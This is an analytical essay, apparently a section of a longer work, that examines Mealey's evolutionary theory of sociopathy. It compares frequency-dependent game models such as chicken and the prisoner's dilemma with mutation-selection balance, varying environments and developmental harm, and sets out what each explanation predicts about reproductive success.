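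Mealey distinguished two forms of "sociopathy." Primary sociopaths are at the extreme of a range of inherited temperaments and feel almost no social emotions, whatever their upbringing. Mealey expected every society to contain a small, constant share of them, drawn equally from all social classes. Secondary sociopaths have a weaker predisposition and become antisocial in response to childhood hardship, so their numbers should rise and fall with social conditions.

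The article put the prevalence of sociopathy at 3–4% of men and less than 1% of women. Much of the evidence concerned inheritance. Twin studies at the time suggested that genetic differences accounted for about 60% of the variation in repeated property crime. Several adoption studies found that children with both a criminal biological parent and a troubled adoptive home were at far greater risk than children with only one of the two.

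One study also fits the idea of two routes. Among lower-class boys, those in a biologically high-risk group were seven times as likely to have been arrested as those in a comparison group. The ratio was higher among middle-class boys (25) and upper-class boys (28) because few of them in the comparison group had been arrested. Mealey took this as a sign that antisocial behaviour in privileged families usually reflects a strong inherited predisposition.

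None of this is direct evidence for or against frequency dependence, because genes and upbringing could both contribute to psychopathy even if psychopaths had the same disadvantage regardless of how common they were.

### From the prisoner's dilemma to chicken

Mealey described social life as a prisoner's dilemma, but that game has no stable mixture when payoffs are fixed and partners meet at random. *Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, and mixed-strategy evolutionary equilibria* (1995), a commentary in the same journal issue, called this two-person model inappropriate. It proposed a game of chicken played across a population, which leads to a fixed proportion of antisocial choices.

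Colman and Wilson (1997), in *Antisocial personality disorder*, built such a model with the replicator dynamics. They wanted to explain why the disorder has a fairly stable prevalence in very different societies, despite growing efforts to reduce antisocial behaviour. In their model, the share of people who habitually behave antisocially settles at a fixed level, which matches the known prevalence when the payoffs are suitable.

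A game of chicken can produce any share of defectors between none and all, so the match is not evidence for the model. In the two-player version, a share of 2% only requires S − P to be 49 times T − R. In hawk-dove terms, the harm from an injury must be 50 times the value of the prize. To test the model, researchers would have to measure these payoffs independently and then check whether they predict the prevalence.

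The prisoner's dilemma could still be the right game if people don't meet at random. Mealey drew on Frank's work on emotions and reputation, and Frank's model produces a stable mixture through assortment. Psychopaths remain rare in chicken because they do badly when they meet each other, and in Frank's model because cooperators learn to avoid them.

Mealey suggested testing part of this with the prediction that sociopaths should do better than average in games with randomly assigned, changing partners, but worse when people can choose whom to play with repeatedly. Two earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments could not test this prediction because they paired sociopaths with each other. A positive result would still be about earnings in a game rather than number of children.

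Colman and Wilson argue that if antisocial behaviour spreads socially rather than genetically, and society removes antisocial people, others will take their places and the population will return to the same equilibrium. That is correct for a single round of removals, but continuous removal would move the equilibrium. In the two-player game, a removal rate equal to half of T − R would halve antisocial people's share of the population for as long as the removals continued.

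### Why would there be a separate type?

Even if antisocial behaviour is negatively frequency-dependent, selection determines only its average frequency, so something else has to explain why a few people specialise in it. For example, guilt may be hard to switch on and off, or deception may improve with practice.

These models predict the share of all encounters in which somebody exploits a partner. That share is not quite the same as the prevalence of psychopathy, because ordinary people exploit partners too. Mealey noted that most people who are arrested are not sociopaths.

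The two-type models also leave out how a continuous trait is inherited. Mealey proposed that many genes contribute to a predisposition that varies continuously across the population. When people with different levels of such a trait have children, many of the children fall in between. The models therefore can't explain why a fixed percentage of people should remain at the extreme unless selection also maintains the genetic variation behind the trait.

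### What do the rival explanations predict?

In the genetic version of the theory, the payoff is the number of children who survive to have children of their own. This version predicts that psychopaths will have more children on average than other people when their share of the population is below equilibrium, fewer when it is above, and the same number when it is at equilibrium.

An alternative to frequency dependence is a balance between mutation and selection, in which harmful mutations keep appearing and selection keeps removing them. Suppose mutations add new carriers equal to 0.1% of the population in each generation, while existing carriers have 5% fewer children than other people. The two effects balance when about 2% of people are carriers. If that share were halved, it would slowly climb back, even though carriers never have an advantage. A low and stable prevalence therefore isn't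 evidence for frequency dependence over mutation-selection balance.

Alternatively, psychopathy may be an advantage in some environments and a handicap in others. Exploiting people may work in a large city, where it is easy to move on, but fail in a village where everyone knows everyone. Movement between such places could maintain both types even if their success never depended on how common they were.

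Psychopathic behaviour might also result from harm during development and have no evolutionary advantage. Abuse, neglect and inconsistent discipline are among the risk factors in Mealey's account of secondary sociopathy. But we'd expect hardship to be associated with antisocial behaviour whether the behaviour is damage or an evolved response to hard conditions. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could compare people with similar childhoods and similar inherited risk. If the response is adaptive, those who become antisocial should have more surviving children than those who don't, at least in the conditions in which it evolved.

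| Explanation | Children of psychopaths, compared with others, when psychopaths are unusually rare | At their usual share | When unusually common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative frequency dependence | More | Equal | Fewer |
| Mutation balanced by selection | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Varying environments | Depends on the environment | Depends on the environment | Depends on the environment |
| Developmental harm | No advantage | No advantage | No advantage |

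Counting children in one country at one time can't establish frequency dependence. If psychopaths had as many children as everyone else, the population might be at its equilibrium, or the trait might have no effect on reproduction. If they had more, they might be below their equilibrium share, or the environment might favour them however common they are. Modern contraception complicates the comparison further by weakening the link between having many partners and having many children.

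Comparing countries would help only if researchers could control for differences in conditions. Psychopaths may be most common where exploiting others is most successful. They would then appear to do better where they were common, even if each additional psychopath made other psychopaths less successful.

The existing observations also do little to test Mealey's theory, because primary sociopathy could explain a similar prevalence across societies and secondary sociopathy could explain any differences. To test it, researchers would need to identify primary sociopaths by something other than their behaviour, such as their physiological responses, and then check whether their share is the same in every society.

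Mealey's article reports how common sociopathy is, how strongly related traits run in families, and which childhood conditions and bodily responses accompany them. In the chicken model, Colman and Wilson could choose the payoffs to fit the prevalence. We infer from the theory, rather than from these measurements, that psychopaths' reproductive advantage shrinks as they become more common and reaches zero at their present numbers.
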